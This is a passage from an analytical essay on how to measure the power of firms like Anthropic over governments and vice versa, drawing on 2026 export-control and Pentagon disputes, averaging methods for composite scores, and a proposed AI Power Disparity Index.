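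In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody concludes instead that the reversal showed how hard it was to maintain the restriction while similar abilities were available elsewhere. This may explain why the controls lasted less than three weeks. But the government lifted them only after Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, so the reversal is weak evidence that the company could resist. The government could control Anthropic, although this could not keep similar abilities out of the world.

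The order may also have affected companies it was not addressed to. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

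Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing, even though the president's executive order of 2 June explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence. He thinks a company that has watched the government punish a competitor can't treat the government's requests as voluntary. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to set the rules and courts to review each case.

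OpenAI's caution resembles that of the politicians in Gary who avoided a pollution law because they expected U.S. Steel to object, but here it was the company that held back. OpenAI might have agreed to the request without the export controls, so we can't be sure they caused it to. The government has not published its framework for testing new models. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that this leaves outsiders unsure which models the framework covers and who has seen it. They therefore can't tell how often companies change their plans to suit the government.

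Anthropic did better in a dispute with the Pentagon. In February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down over his concern that the armed forces might use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In August a judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) covers both decisions.

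The Pentagon may therefore go on removing Claude from its systems and forbid its use in defence work. This punishes Anthropic but does not force it to accept the uses it objected to. A firm that investors were willing to value at $1.5 trillion two months later could withstand losing one customer. So the same government had nearly complete power over whether Anthropic could offer two models to the public, but much less over the terms on which it would work for the armed forces.

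The appeals court's reasoning also shows why a state might worry about a supplier. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it stopped doing national-security work the Pentagon considered necessary. If the armed forces had depended heavily on Claude and had no substitute, that possibility would have given Anthropic real coercive power. The Pentagon looked elsewhere before it became that dependent.

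State governments can also restrict the company's growth. Ortutay reports that the newly elected governors of Texas and Georgia have promised to stop construction of new data centres. Anthropic can go to court or build elsewhere, but it can't build where a government is able and determined to prevent it.

### Can several criteria give one score?

Anyone who wants to say that Google is more dominant than the East India Company has to combine the columns of the table. The usual way is to give each criterion a score from 0 to 1 and take an average. Suppose firm A scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on three criteria, while firm B scores 0.35 on all of them. On the ordinary average, A leads by 0.37 to 0.35:

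average for A = (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.37

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the cube root, because there are three of them:

geometric mean for A = (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.21

B's geometric mean is still 0.35, so B now leads by a wide margin. The geometric mean penalises uneven scores, whereas the ordinary average lets a high score in one place fully make up for low scores elsewhere. The United Nations Development Programme switched to the geometric mean in 2010 for the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, partly so that a country's high income would not completely hide poor schooling.

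The ranking also depends on the weights. If the other two criteria split the remaining weight equally, A leads on the ordinary average only when its strong criterion has more than 31% of the total. Equal weights give that criterion 33%, so a very small change would reverse the ranking. On the geometric mean, the strong criterion would need more than 57% of the weight for A to lead.

Even with equal weights, a ranking depends on how one divides up the criteria. A ranking that gave separate scores for revenue, profit and market value would count economic capture three times. The five criteria here overlap as well, because a firm with a strong hold on its market can usually keep more of the gain.

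An ordinary average can also change its ranking when nothing about the two firms has changed. Suppose a ranking scores each firm's revenue and number of users as a fraction of the highest figure on the list, at first $100 billion and 1,000 million users. Then another firm joins the list with revenue of $200 billion:

| | Revenue | Users | Average at first | Average after the new firm joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
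| Firm X | $80 billion | 400 million | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Firm Y | $40 billion | 700 million | 0.55 | 0.45 |

X leads at first, but Y leads after the newcomer halves both firms' revenue scores, because X's overall score depended more on revenue. The geometric mean would keep X ahead both times, since halving the revenue scores reduces both firms' results by the same proportion.

But the geometric mean is zero if any score is zero. Engelbart had no coercive power, so he would score zero overall however many people used his devices. Small changes in very low scores also have too much influence. Raising coercion from 0.01 to 0.02 would increase a firm's total by the same percentage as raising use from 0.45 to 0.90, although the firm might only have hired a few more security guards to raise its coercion score.

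The choice depends on what one thinks dominance requires. If any one kind of dominance is enough, the highest score is the best summary, and A ranks well ahead with 0.9. If a world-dominating actor must be strong everywhere, so that nobody can attack it at a weak point, the lowest score is better, and B ranks first with 0.35 to A's 0.1. Using either kind of average assumes something in between, and the data can't show which assumption is right.

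Some comparisons don't require weighting the criteria. Google's grades in the table are at least as high as Microsoft's in every column, so any sensible formula would put Google level or ahead. Most pairs do need weights, because each side leads on a different criterion. Nvidia, for example, has a stronger market position than the East India Company had in many of its trades, but the Company governed people and Nvidia never has.

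### Why one number for power can mislead

*Power and International Relations* (2016), by the political scientist David Baldwin, gives reasons to distrust single scores for power. People can add up the value of a house, a car and a loan because each can be measured in money. Votes in a parliament, warships and control of a market have no such common measure. Power that works for one purpose may also be useless for another. In an earlier article, Baldwin used the example of the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship that North Korea captured in 1968. Aircraft with nuclear weapons could help to deter a nuclear attack, but they were of little use in rescuing the ship at short notice.

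Baldwin also warned against measuring power by resources alone, which is Morriss's vehicle fallacy, and against starting to measure before deciding what power includes.

A proposal for an AI Power Disparity Index tries to follow this advice. It would track how power is changing among four groups: technology companies, governments, universities and civil society, which covers the general public and campaigning organisations. The researchers who designed it took most of its structure from Dahl. For each pair of actors, the index would record:

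- the bases of power, meaning resources such as money, data, computing power or legal authority;
- the means by which the first actor uses those resources;
- the scope, meaning which parts of the other's behaviour it can affect;
- the degree, meaning how far it changes the probability of each action;
- the cost to the first actor of using its power;
- the cost to the other of complying.

In 1962 the economist John Harsanyi suggested adding costs to Dahl's scheme. They matter because a government that can get its way only by damaging its own economy has less usable power than one that can do so by sending a letter. Another dimension, domain, is the number or importance of the actors subject to someone's power.

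Anthropic's two disputes show how the entries might look:

| | Government over Anthropic, June 2026 | Anthropic over the Pentagon, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Legal authority over exports | A capable model already in Pentagon systems |
| Means | An order with immediate effect | Refusing to drop its conditions |
| Scope | Who could use two models | What the armed forces could do with Claude |
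| Degree | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |
| Cost of using the power | American security teams lost Mythos 5 for two weeks | Lost defence work |
| Cost of complying | Nearly three weeks without sales of the newest models | Limits on surveillance and weapons |

Averaging the two degrees would give about 0.5, which matches neither dispute. The index's designers therefore propose to publish the separate assessments, together with a profile of each actor and a written report. They think a government should have more say over regulation than a company, so they don't aim for equal power.

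The full index would need 72 entries, because four groups have 12 relationships between them (each can have power over the other three) and each relationship has six dimensions. If the index treated ten technology companies separately, as its designers suggest it might, there would be 13 actors, 156 relationships and 936 entries. Some entries are impossible to observe, such as the chance that a company would have acted differently without a government's request.

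The designers suggest asking experts from all four groups to choose the measures by the Delphi method, in which they answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again until their views stop changing much. Anonymity should make it easier for a campaigner to disagree with a famous company's chief scientist. But experts can agree and still be wrong, and a company's staff may have good reasons to play down its power.

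The index exists only as a plan, but its designers already infer from growing private investment, cheaper hardware and widely available capable models that technology companies are gaining power over the other groups. Baldwin would probably question this inference because all three are bases of power, and a company could double its investment and still have to withdraw a model on the day a government ordered it to.
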